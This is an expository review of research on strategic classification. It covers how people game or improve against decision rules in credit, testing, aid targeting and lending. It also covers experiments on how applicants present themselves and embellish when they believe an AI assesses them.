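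Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally if looking more qualified always takes more effort or money and looking less qualified takes none. Any rule that is more accurate after people respond than the rule that would be best without gaming also has a higher social burden. An institution may therefore prefer a cutoff between the one that is best without gaming and the one that is most accurate after people respond. They give the example of an aid organization after a natural disaster. The people who most need help may be the least able to obtain proof of it, but accepting every gamed claim would use up money meant for them.

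Retraining can lead to such a compromise without anyone intending it. If the test's pass mark is 50 and the institution later learns who was qualified, it finds that almost everyone who scored exactly 50 was unqualified, so it raises the mark. Once the mark reaches 55, half the people who score exactly 55 are qualified, and the institution no longer gains by rejecting them. Every mark from 55 to 60 is performatively stable, but only 60 is optimal. Milli and colleagues proved that stable cutoffs generally form a range, and that the highest cutoff in it is both the most accurate and the most burdensome.

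The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a larger share of them would have to raise their scores to pass a high cutoff. Raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed that every point was equally hard to gain and didn't observe what borrowers did to raise their scores.

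Two groups with identical scores can still need different amounts of effort to raise them. If half the applicants in the test example have no free evenings and need two units of effort per point, they can gain only five points before the effort outweighs the prize. With a mark of 60, 25 qualified people in this group fail. With a mark of 55 they all pass, but so do 25 unqualified people in the other group. Every mark in between also produces 25 errors, and no single mark can sort both groups correctly. Milli and colleagues mention concurrent work in which subsidizing the group that needs more effort could leave everyone worse off.

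### When gaming leaves a prediction intact

Many institutions use a predicted number directly, for example to decide how much to lend, and in that case widespread gaming may not reduce accuracy. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) analyze linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight and add an intercept. With one feature x and weight β, a person who raises x by m gains βm. They assume that raising x by m costs ½cm², where c is larger for people who find gaming harder. Each further step costs more than the one before, so a person stops when the next step would cost as much as it gains. That happens when cm = β, so m = β/c.

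If c is the same for everyone, everyone's feature rises by β/c and everyone's prediction rises by β²/c. The institution can subtract β²/c from the intercept, which makes its predictions exactly as accurate as before. If β = 2 and c = 1, each person spends two units of effort and ends up with the same prediction they would have had if nobody had changed their feature. An institution that looks only at its error rate won't notice this wasted effort.

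Predictions become less accurate when some people can change a feature more easily than others. Suppose the rule gives a feature a weight of 2, and a random half of the people raise that feature by 2 while the other half can't change it at all. Predictions rise by 4 for the first half and don't change for the second. If the institution lowers the intercept by 2, the average rise, its predictions are still 2 too high for the first half and are now 2 too low for the second. The variance of the error goes up by 4, and no choice of intercept can reduce it, because the institution doesn't know who changed the feature.

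The institution can reduce the damage by putting less weight on the feature. Each prediction moves by β²/c, so the added variance grows with the fourth power of the weight, and halving the weight divides that variance by 16. But a smaller weight also uses less of the feature's real information, so the best rule balances the two losses. In this example, if natural values of the feature have a standard deviation of 2, the best weight is about 1.54 instead of 2. The extra error variance, including the loss from the smaller weight, is then about 2.25 instead of 4.

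In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a more extreme case with three features, in which gaming was ten times as hard for a random half of the people as for the other half. They chose the numbers to show how bad the problem can get.

| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
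| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule puts a weight of about 3 on the feature that is easiest to game. By the formula above, this raises predictions by about 9 for people who find gaming hard and 90 for people who find it easy. The average rise accounts for roughly three fifths of the error of 4,198, and a better intercept would remove that part. The rest arises because some people can game the feature more easily than others. Retraining doesn't help, because successive rules alternate between giving the feature a large weight and giving it almost none. The rule that anticipates gaming has a much higher error on the training data, so an institution that chose among rules by their error on past data would reject it.

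Differences in how easily people can game a rule can also make its predictions more accurate, if the right people find gaming easy. In a 1973 model of the job market, the economist Michael Spence showed that education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, provided that able people find it easier to get. The same can happen with a lender's rule. Suppose that before anyone games the rule, its predictions are 2 too low for half the borrowers and 2 too high for the other half. As before, half the borrowers can raise their predictions by 4, and the lender then corrects the intercept.

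| Who can game the rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 |
| A random half | 8 |
| The half who were getting too little | 0 |
| The half who were getting too much | 16 |

In the third row, the people who game the rule are exactly those it had underrated, so the predictions become perfect. Björkegren and colleagues accordingly find that an institution should tend to put more weight on features that deserving people find easier to change. To do so, it needs to know how the difficulty of changing a feature relates to the quality it wants to predict, and its existing records may not contain this information. Björkegren and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showing that hidden differences in people's ability to game muddle the relationship between behavior and quality.

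### Where gaming ends and improvement begins

In the models described so far, no one becomes better qualified. Buying books without reading them and paying off a debt both change a feature, but paying off a debt also leaves a borrower with more money for future repayments. A common way to separate gaming from improvement is to ask whether the feature causes the outcome. Debt affects repayment, so paying it off counts as improvement. Opening another credit card and not using it lowers the share of available credit in use, which can raise a credit score without making the borrower better able to repay.

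Exam coaching shows that whether someone is gaming a rule or improving depends on what they do, not just on which feature changes. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge of algebra. A tutor who explains algebra raises both the knowledge and the score, while one who teaches pupils to eliminate unlikely answers raises only the score. An institution that sees only scores can't tell these pupils apart. An employer has the same problem with an applicant who memorizes solutions to common interview questions.

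Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement also depends on what the institution wants to predict. Learning to work quickly under time pressure is gaming if the exam is meant to measure algebra, but improvement if it is meant to predict results in a degree course with its own timed exams.

Some changes are partly gaming and partly improvement. Suppose a school's rule adds two points to a pupil's predicted result for each weekly hour of study, because pupils who study more get better results. They do better partly because keen pupils study more and would do well anyway. An extra hour of study itself adds only one point. A pupil who hears about the rule and studies five more hours a week raises the prediction by ten points and the result by five. The pupil has learned something, but the prediction is now five points too high.

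Improvement can therefore make an existing rule less accurate, and gaming can make it more accurate if the people doing it are ones the rule would otherwise misjudge. An institution can't tell from a change in its error rate alone whether people are improving or gaming the rule.

### Choosing between faking and improving

In more recent models, people can choose how to respond. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate their score, improve or do nothing. Improving takes more effort or money than manipulating but tends to raise the score more, and the result of either is uncertain. Each person weighs the added chance of acceptance against the effort or money required.

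In an example with invented numbers, faking costs a tenth of what acceptance is worth, and improving costs three tenths. Faking adds between 0 and 10 points and improving adds between 0 and 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone two points below the passing score has an 80% chance of acceptance by faking and a 90% chance by improving, so faking is better because the extra 10 percentage points aren't worth the extra cost. For someone eight points below, the chances are 20% and 60%, so improving is better. With these numbers, people fake if they are less than 4 points short, improve if they are between 4 and 14 points short, and otherwise give up.

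If the pass mark is 50, unqualified people who start between 46 and 50 will fake a passing score. Raising the mark to 54 puts them far enough below it that they improve instead. Qualified people who start between 50 and 54 will now fake their way past the mark, but this doesn't harm the institution because they were already qualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find this pattern in their general model and conclude that a firm can lead more people to improve even when it anticipates strategic behavior purely for its own benefit.

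Raising the mark from 50 to 54 also has a drawback in this illustration, because people who start between 36 and 40 would have improved to reach 50 but give up at 54. The higher mark stops unqualified people from faking, but if applicants are spread evenly, the same number of them improve as before. The model also assumes that everyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified, which makes strict marks look better than they would if some people tried and failed.

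Lowering the mark for one group can have the opposite effect, because more of its unqualified members can then reach it by faking. In simulations based on American credit score statistics, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that imposing a fairness requirement without anticipating people's responses could weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. A firm that anticipated those responses could meet the same requirement and preserve the incentive.

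*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models strategies as spreading through a population according to how well they have worked for others, rather than assuming that people calculate a best response. Unqualified people either fake or improve, qualified people decide whether to spend resources on looking better, and institutions choose a low, medium or high cutoff. Without good detection of faking, institutions tend to become strict, and qualified people spend a lot of resources to get in. Better detection reduces this spending and can lead unqualified people to improve.

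Institutions can also offer recourse, which means telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted. Couto and colleagues found that recourse can steer the population toward improvement. When strict institutions offer it, there may be a cycle in which people improve, institutions relax their cutoffs, faking spreads, and institutions become strict again. In some conditions, faking by unqualified people eventually prevails when institutions adjust their cutoffs faster, so an institution can't assume that more frequent retraining will protect it from faking.

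In other models, people copy one another directly. According to Couto and colleagues, Barsotti and others combined individual calculation with imitation in earlier work, and found that gaming damaged classification less when people relied more on imitation. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh describe a model by Xie and others in which only unqualified people act strategically, by imitating qualified ones. These results all concern simulated or idealized populations, so they show what behavior could follow from copying, but not how often real applicants copy.

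### If people don't know the rule

To choose a best response, a person has to know the rule, know what each change would require and work out which change is worth making. Milli and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and note that people may learn to game a rule only gradually. Their example is self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Even people who are told the rule may struggle to use it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report that people in focus groups had trouble with decimals and complicated formulas. The researchers therefore offered participants in their Kenyan field experiment 3 shillings per 10 text messages instead of 0.3 shillings per message.

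The case for raising a cutoff depends heavily on how many people respond. Suppose that in the earlier test, with a thousand applicants and equal costs, only half of the applicants know they can raise their scores. With a mark of 50, 50 unqualified people get in by gaming. A mark of 60 keeps them out but rejects 50 qualified people who didn't know to raise their scores. Every mark in between also produces 50 errors. Raising the mark makes the institution more accurate if more than half the people near it respond, and less accurate if fewer than half do. For this reason, Milli and colleagues suggest raising a cutoff gradually, as people learn how the rule works.

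Their measure of social burden doesn't assume that people fully know the rule, because it counts the money or effort a qualified person would need to meet the rule, whether or not that person realizes it. It does require an estimate of those amounts. The finding that unequal gaming makes linear predictions less accurate doesn't depend on full knowledge either, since a person who doesn't know the rule behaves like one who lacks the means to game it.

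However, equal costs do no harm only if everyone responds to the rule. If the rule leaks to a random half of the population, the error variance in the linear example rises by 4, even though everyone has the same costs. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is fragile because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work out a good deal about it from its decisions. In this example, the institution could restore its accuracy by telling everyone else the rule and adjusting the intercept, but the other half would then spend effort on gaming too.

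## How much accuracy is lost once people know the rule

The accuracy an institution loses by disclosing a decision rule depends on how many people respond and how unevenly, and neither can be worked out from theory. Björkegren and colleagues measured the loss in Nairobi in late 2019 and early 2020, using a phone app that paid people if it classified them as, for example, high-income. Telling participants the rule raised the error of ordinary rules by 23%. The loss was 9.3% with rules designed to account for gaming.

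### Weekly challenges in Nairobi

The app imitated digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to using records of applicants' phone use. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) calls the experiment a stress test of their method.

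The study had 1,557 adult participants. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery levels and the apps they opened. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a randomly assigned challenge that ran until the following Tuesday. Participants earned about 100 Kenyan shillings, or one US dollar, for uploading their data, plus whatever the challenge paid.

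For the first 19 weeks, most challenges paid for a single behavior. One offered 3 shillings for every text sent after 6 pm, and another started at 100 shillings and deducted 3 for every call received during working hours. About a third of participants each week got a control challenge, which required nothing of them. In the last eight weeks, the challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that a participant was a high earner or had some other characteristic.

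The single-behavior challenges let the researchers estimate manipulation costs. They treated a participant's behavior in control weeks as natural and measured how much it changed in weeks with an incentive. The cost parameter c in the best-response formula is the incentive divided by this change. For example, if paying 2 shillings per call leads to four extra calls a week, c is 0.5. Responses were roughly proportional to the incentive, as the formula requires, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

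| Behavior | Estimated c | Extra per week if each one pays a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Second added to the average evening call | 19,761 | almost none |

Participants could get extra texts almost as easily as they could send them, presumably by asking friends to write. Individual estimates are rough. A simpler analysis found about 25 extra texts for each cent of incentive, with a standard error of 16. A linear rule becomes less accurate because people differ in how easily they can change their behavior. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th, and good technical skills explained only a little of the difference.

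Outsiders were poor at guessing which behaviors are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. For seven behaviors used in the income and intelligence rules, their answers implied values of c between 3.8 and 5.9, while the experiment's estimates ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. Respondents thought these behaviors were about equally hard to change, but the difficulty differed by up to a factor of a hundred. A developer who relies on intuition to avoid gameable features could easily choose the wrong ones.

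### What disclosure did to the error

For the final weeks, the researchers built two kinds of rule for each of eight outcomes, including income, intelligence, marital status and the number of texts a participant had sent in an earlier week. The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The adjusted rules used the estimated manipulation costs to account for expected gaming. Each rule had at most three features.

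The standard income rule added 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls but subtracted only 0.11 for each text sent, because people can easily send fewer. It did not count texts received, and it subtracted 0.12 for each evening text.

Some participants got an opaque challenge, which showed only which outcome the app was predicting and how much they could earn. Others got a transparent one, which also showed the formula in plain language and included a calculator with sliders for trying out different behavior. Nobody who had seen the formula for an outcome later got an opaque challenge for it. The researchers knew from surveys and earlier phone records what each person would have earned from a perfect prediction. They measured error as the root mean square of the gap between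 that amount and the rule's payment, which gives large gaps extra weight.

| What participants knew | Error of standard rules | Error of adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Only what the app was guessing | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The rule itself | $4.64 | $4.13 |

In their October 2025 manuscript, Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosing the standard rules at 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The 9.3% figure, with a standard error of 4.2 points, compares a disclosed adjusted rule with a secret standard one, which is the right comparison for an institution that relies on secrecy and is considering giving it up. The adjusted rules' error rose by about 11% when participants learned them. The online appendix, posted by the journal's publisher in August 2026, gives the same errors as the manuscript for both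 kinds of rule, secret and disclosed. The 23% loss would be roughly 50% in squared error, the measure most theoretical work uses.

The adjusted rules were slightly less accurate than the unadjusted ones in the control weeks, but they had 11% less error once participants knew the rules (p = 0.021). They also paid out less, at $3.54 per participant per week compared with $3.96.

Participants who knew only what the app was guessing reduced its accuracy little, if at all. The standard rules' error was 3% higher than in control weeks, within the margin of error. These participants had a reason to change their behavior but didn't know how. Across outcomes, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction that raised their pay, compared with 75.4% for participants who had the formula. In the opaque income challenge, people made fewer calls and sent more texts on average. Both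 changes would have lowered their pay, though neither was statistically significant. The 23% therefore measures the effect of learning the rule, beyond any effect of knowing that a predictor is in use.

Even participants who had the formula varied widely in how they responded. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt use an early version of these results to question the usual assumption that everyone games a rule perfectly. They argue that in the standard model, a stable rule may exist only if everyone does.

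### How far to trust the 23%

The average combines outcomes that disclosure affected very differently. For income, the standard rule's error rose by less than 4%, from $3.55 to $3.68, which is not a statistically significant change. Error must have risen much more for other outcomes. One of these was probably the number of texts sent in an earlier week, since texts are the obvious predictor of texting and are very easy to change.

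The income challenge also gave people little reason to game the rule. The advertised maximum was 1,000 shillings, but ten extra calls paid about 6 cents. Someone who started at 300 shillings would have needed more than 1,100 extra calls in a week to reach the maximum. A typical participant who gamed the standard rule as much as was worthwhile would have earned about 5 cents more, according to the best-response formula.

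Phone use was a poor predictor of income in the first place. A regression on ten features explained only 2.6% of the variation, so paying everyone the average amount would have produced an error only about 1% higher. A 4% loss of accuracy is therefore enough to make the rule worse than paying everyone the average.

The 23% figure did not reappear in an appendix check in which Björkegren and colleagues left out participants who had earlier been paid to change the same behaviors that a later rule used, which might have given them practice. Without those people, the standard rules had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure seemed to help. But the figure for the secret rules is very imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, and the apparent improvement could easily be chance. The adjusted rules still did better than the standard ones after disclosure, with an error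 of $4.11. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that anticipating gaming helps than it is for any particular estimate of the loss from disclosure.

The choice of outcomes probably made the loss larger than it would be for a typical rule. The researchers favored outcomes for which the standard and adjusted rules differed enough to be worth testing, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. Even so, participants gamed the standard rules much less than the researchers' model had predicted. The model predicted an error of about $7.80 for these rules after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. For the adjusted rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

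An institution may not need such precise estimates of how hard each feature is to game. In simulations of the income rule based on the Kenyan data, the standard rule had an error of $3.88 after disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the adjusted rule, $3.60 for a rule that excluded the more gameable half of the features, and $3.64 for one built from the survey respondents' guesses. Excluding gameable features didn't help predict intelligence, because it also removed the useful ones.

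A real lender could lose more or less than this. The study's rules were short, and participants had a calculator, while a credit model may use hundreds of features, too many for any borrower to track. But borrowers have longer to learn and more to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day. The experiment also limited payments to between 50 and 1,000 shillings, so no single prediction could cost much more than $10.

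Participants also had no way to change the facts the app was predicting. A week of extra phone calls couldn't alter a previously reported income, for example, so any response to the rule was gaming. A lender whose rule rewarded real improvement, such as paying off debts, might lose less accuracy.

### Officials, households and lenders

Local officials did most of the adapting in Colombia, whereas in Kenya it was the people the app scored. The Colombian government used a formula to score households' poverty and decide who qualified for social programs. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in 2011 that, once local officials had the formula, unusually many households scored just on the qualifying side of the cutoff. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families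 hiding their belongings, or borrowing children, before an interview.

An official who can enter any answers they like can very easily produce a qualifying score, and can do so for hundreds of households. How hard it is for a family to change its circumstances is then a poor guide to how much gaming to expect. The 7% is a share of spending, so it can't be compared with the 23% from Kenya. A household that an official pushed across the cutoff may have been almost as poor as one that qualified honestly. In that case the money was misdirected, but the score was only slightly wrong.

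Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied an experiment in which the Indonesian government added, in some randomly chosen provinces, a question about flat-screen televisions to the census it used to target aid. According to Björkegren and colleagues, people who had been asked the question underreported their televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey to look poorer. Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in television sales. The question changed people's answers but apparently not what they bought, since hiding a television from an interviewer takes much less effort than giving it up.

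The 16% doesn't measure lost accuracy either. A poverty score uses many features, and this one may have given televisions little weight. If every owner had been equally likely to deny having a television, the answers would still have provided some information about wealth, and giving them less weight would have allowed for the false ones. The score would lose more accuracy if the better-off owners were the ones who lied.

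American mortgage lenders changed what a default model was predicting, whether or not borrowers knew about the model. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, the economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. During that period, lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors, who saw only a few facts about each borrower, such as a credit score. A loan officer might also know that a borrower's job was insecure, but this didn't affect the loan's sale price, so lenders increasingly ignored such information. As a result, among borrowers who looked the same to investors, the ones who got loans became riskier.

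A model fitted to the early loans predicted too few defaults among later ones. The errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most, as one would expect if the lenders' behavior was responsible. Falling house prices may also account for some of the later defaults. The model could fail without any borrower faking anything, because a credit score of 620 indicated a higher risk of default once loan officers stopped checking the rest of the application.

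Only the Kenyan experiment compared the same rules with and without disclosure and measured the error directly. The other cases show that gaming can be extensive, and that the people who adapt to a model may not be the people it scores.

### Whether retraining recovers the loss

Björkegren and colleagues did not retrain the Kenyan rules on gamed data during the experiment, but they simulated doing so afterward, using their estimates of how hard it was for people to manipulate their behavior. In each round, they fitted a new standard rule to the behavior the previous one would have produced. After about four rounds, the retrained rules were nearly as accurate as the adjusted ones, but further retraining made them worse. The deterioration was small for income, but for intelligence the error was eventually higher than before any retraining.

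Retraining can be more stable when it uses all past data instead of only the latest round. In the researchers' artificial example with three features, retraining on the latest data alone never settled. When each new rule used all the data so far, the squared error fell to 10.1 by the third rule and settled at 7.2, close to the 6.9 of the rule designed to anticipate gaming. An institution that retrained this way would end up with a good rule, but only after two rounds of very bad decisions.

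Even when retraining reaches stable weights, those weights tend to be too large. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that an institution can make more accurate decisions by committing to give people's data less weight than the data seem to justify. This commitment is hard to keep because raising the weight again will always seem to improve the rule.

In the earlier example, where only a random half of the people can game the feature, gaming adds 4 to the variance of the errors if the feature keeps its original weight of 2. The best weight, 1.54, reduces the added variance to 2.25. Retraining settles at a weight of about 1.70, where the added variance is 2.44. If an institution used 1.54, a weight of 1.74 would fit its latest data better, and retraining would move the weight back to about 1.70.

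In this example, retraining recovers most of what the institution can recover. It would have done less for the mortgage model. Refitting that model to later loans would have raised its predictions to match the higher default rate, but investors still wouldn't have known which borrowers had insecure jobs. The refitting would also have come late, because lenders wait months or years to find out who defaults and keep making loans in the meantime.

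## Guessing what the AI wants

In Nairobi, participants who knew only what the app was predicting hardly affected its accuracy, because they didn't know which way to change their behavior. Job applicants who learn that software will assess them usually know just as little about the decision rule. But many of them share a belief about what AI scores highly, so they tend to make similar guesses about how to behave.

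### The belief that AI prefers analytical people

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less guided by feeling and intuition than people who expected a human assessor.

In a pilot study, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The researchers couldn't fully randomize who saw which advertisement, so their controlled experiments are better evidence. In those, they told a random half of the participants that an AI would assess them for a job or a college place and the other half that a human would, then asked everyone how they would approach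 a task.

| Study | People | Analytical rating, AI assessor | Analytical rating, human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork applicants | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| College admission | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Representative US sample (scale reversed to match) | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| AI and human groups in the first round of a two-round study | part of 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

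The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0.44 means that the average person facing an AI claims to be more analytical than about 67% of the people facing a human claim to be.

The two-round study also had a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. Their average rating was 5.42. The average was 0.18 higher with a human assessor and 0.43 higher with an AI assessor. The unassessed group's answers aren't necessarily accurate, but they had less reason to impress anyone.

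Answers to a questionnaire have no consequences for the people giving them, so Goergen and colleagues also ran experiments in which people competed for places in a research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if a person puts all four first, 26 if all four come last, and 18 if the person has no overall preference.

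| Experiment | AI assessor | Human assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 16 | 18 | none |
| Third group questions its own expectations of the AI | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Third group hears that AI may value intuition | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Third group has an AI assessor first, then a human decision | 18 | 20 | 19 |

These are medians, and lower numbers mean people described themselves as more analytical. The differences are small but were in the same direction every time. Adding a human who makes the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

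The middle two experiments tested whether a belief about AI causes the shift. In the college study, participants had rated how much they expected their assessor to emphasize analytical qualities, averaging 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Statistically, this difference in belief accounted for about three quarters of the difference in how analytical people claimed to be. But the researchers had only measured the belief, so something else might have affected both answers. In a later experiment, they asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm could be wrong. Those participants then presented themselves much as people did when a human assessed them.

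In the other experiment, the researchers told people that it was a mistake to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions and intuition. These participants made themselves look more intuitive than people with a human assessor did. They may still have been guessing what would win them a place, taking the correction as a hint.

People also guess whether an AI is involved at all. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company hadn't told them who or what was judging them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm tended to report adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

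### Who gets selected

As with coaching, a shift that is the same for everyone matters only to an employer with a fixed cutoff. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer selected people who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would be selected only when an AI assessed them. They chose that cutoff themselves, but other cutoffs gave similar patterns. The 27% overstates the effect, because people seldom answer a questionnaire the same way twice, so some would have crossed the cutoff by chance.

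In the representative sample, the shift was larger among younger people and no longer statistically clear above the age of about 62. An employer that ranked applicants on this scale would therefore probably favor younger ones slightly more with an AI assessor than with a human one. How much people knew about AI, or liked it, made no detectable difference to the shift. Goergen and colleagues didn't follow anyone into a job, so they couldn't measure how much worse the answers became at predicting job performance.

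People may guess wrong about what the AI wants. The interview software in another set of experiments produced an "affinity" score, which its maker describes as a measure of traits such as politeness, compassion and cooperation. An applicant who hid all feeling to seem logical could have lowered that score.

### Embellishing for an AI

Lakhiwal and colleagues (2026) report those experiments in *From Opacity to Transparency*. In the first, 466 people recorded video answers to interview questions for a managerial job and could earn a bonus for doing well. The researchers told one group that a human would evaluate the videos and another that an AI would. A third group also had an AI evaluator but received an explanation of it. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, such a group learned that the system would examine their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words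 and certain keywords, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

Afterward, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had invented accomplishments, told fictional stories or passed off other people's experiences as their own. People with the unexplained AI scored 0.45 points higher than people with a human evaluator, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. They also rated their honest self-promotion, such as bringing up relevant experience, 0.45 points lower. People with the explained AI did not differ significantly from the human-evaluator group on either measure.

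Most people admitted to little embellishment in any condition. On a scale starting at 1, the average answer was about 2.05 with the unexplained AI and 1.51 with the explained one. Tripling the bonus to $12 produced similar averages of 1.86 and 1.48.

Self-reports of lying may be inaccurate, and a bonus of a few dollars is a weaker incentive than a job. To raise the stakes, Lakhiwal and colleagues paid people $3 to write a short text and invited them to apply for a second writing job, which paid $50 for two hours and had 100 places. The 398 applicants recorded an interview. This time the researchers explained the criteria to some applicants with a human evaluator as well as some with an AI evaluator, making four groups. Applicants who weren't told the AI's criteria again reported the most embellishment, 0.42 points more than those with a human evaluator. Explaining the AI's criteria removed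 most of that gap, while explaining the human's criteria had no effect.

Independent raters then read each applicant's earlier text, watched the interview, and judged how much the applicant was embellishing and how well the interview went.

| What applicants expected | Embellishment seen by raters (1 to 7) | Interview rating (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 2.92 | +0.17 |
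| Human evaluator, criteria explained | 2.91 | +0.07 |
| AI evaluator | 3.55 | −0.23 |
| AI evaluator, criteria explained | 3.05 | +0.01 |

The applicants who embellished for the AI therefore did worse when people evaluated them. The improvement in interview ratings from explaining the AI's criteria is less certain than the other findings, because chance alone could produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten.

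The software didn't penalize embellishment. In the first experiment, people with the unexplained AI reported the most lying, but they received an average affinity score of 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for each of the other two groups. The score is supposed to measure trustworthiness, among other traits. It is based on facial expressions, so a made-up accomplishment can lower it only if the applicant's expression changes.

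A human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. The researchers showed the first experiment's videos to 932 evaluators, half of whom also saw the AI's scores. According to the abstract of *From Opacity to Transparency*, evaluators who saw the scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgment. An employer that adds a recruiter to catch exaggeration may lose much of the benefit by showing the recruiter the score first.

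It is less clear why people embellish more for an AI. Lakhiwal told the University of Georgia that applicants seemed to be "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation" because they had no idea what the evaluator was looking for. Or they may have expected to get away with it. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) reports that an AI interviewer increases people's intention to fake, and that beliefs about how well AI and humans detect faking help explain the increase. An explanation of the software that mentions facial analysis could reduce lying either by removing uncertainty or by making the software sound like a lie detector. The results fit both accounts. The difference matters to employers because software that only sounds like a lie detector will not deter people for long.

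### Seeing the rule and misreading it

People who see an AI's whole scoring rule can still respond badly to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people a bar chart of the weights an AI system gave to parts of a college application. Participants advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation among those parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each hour after that by 1 point.

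| Features and weights | People | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important feature, by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-feature version, time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some there. Some participants also favored the résumé when the weights were similar, apparently because it started with a lower score.

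Many of these mistakes may lower an applicant's score only slightly. When two features had unequal weights, the best split was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. If the weights were 75% and 25%, that split would raise the total score by 25 points. The participants' average split, a little under six hours and a little over four, would raise it by 23.6 points. The 1.4-point difference would matter only to applicants close to the cutoff.

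Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that an institution can be worse off when people are bad at gaming its rule. In the earlier test with a thousand applicants, where those who start at 50 or above are qualified and everyone can gain up to ten points, misreading the rule does much the same damage as not knowing it.

If a third of those who try to reach the pass mark misread the rule and fall short, 60 is still the best mark, but 33 qualified people now fail instead of none. So even an institution that knows about the misreading makes more errors than it would if everyone gamed the rule skillfully. In the general result, misreading also hurts an institution that hasn't allowed for it when most of the people who fall short are qualified, with each kind of error weighted by how much it matters.

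In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In their model, unlike the rational best-response model, people weigh losses, including effort, more heavily than gains. They also judge their chances against a rough sense of where they stand, and overestimate small probabilities.

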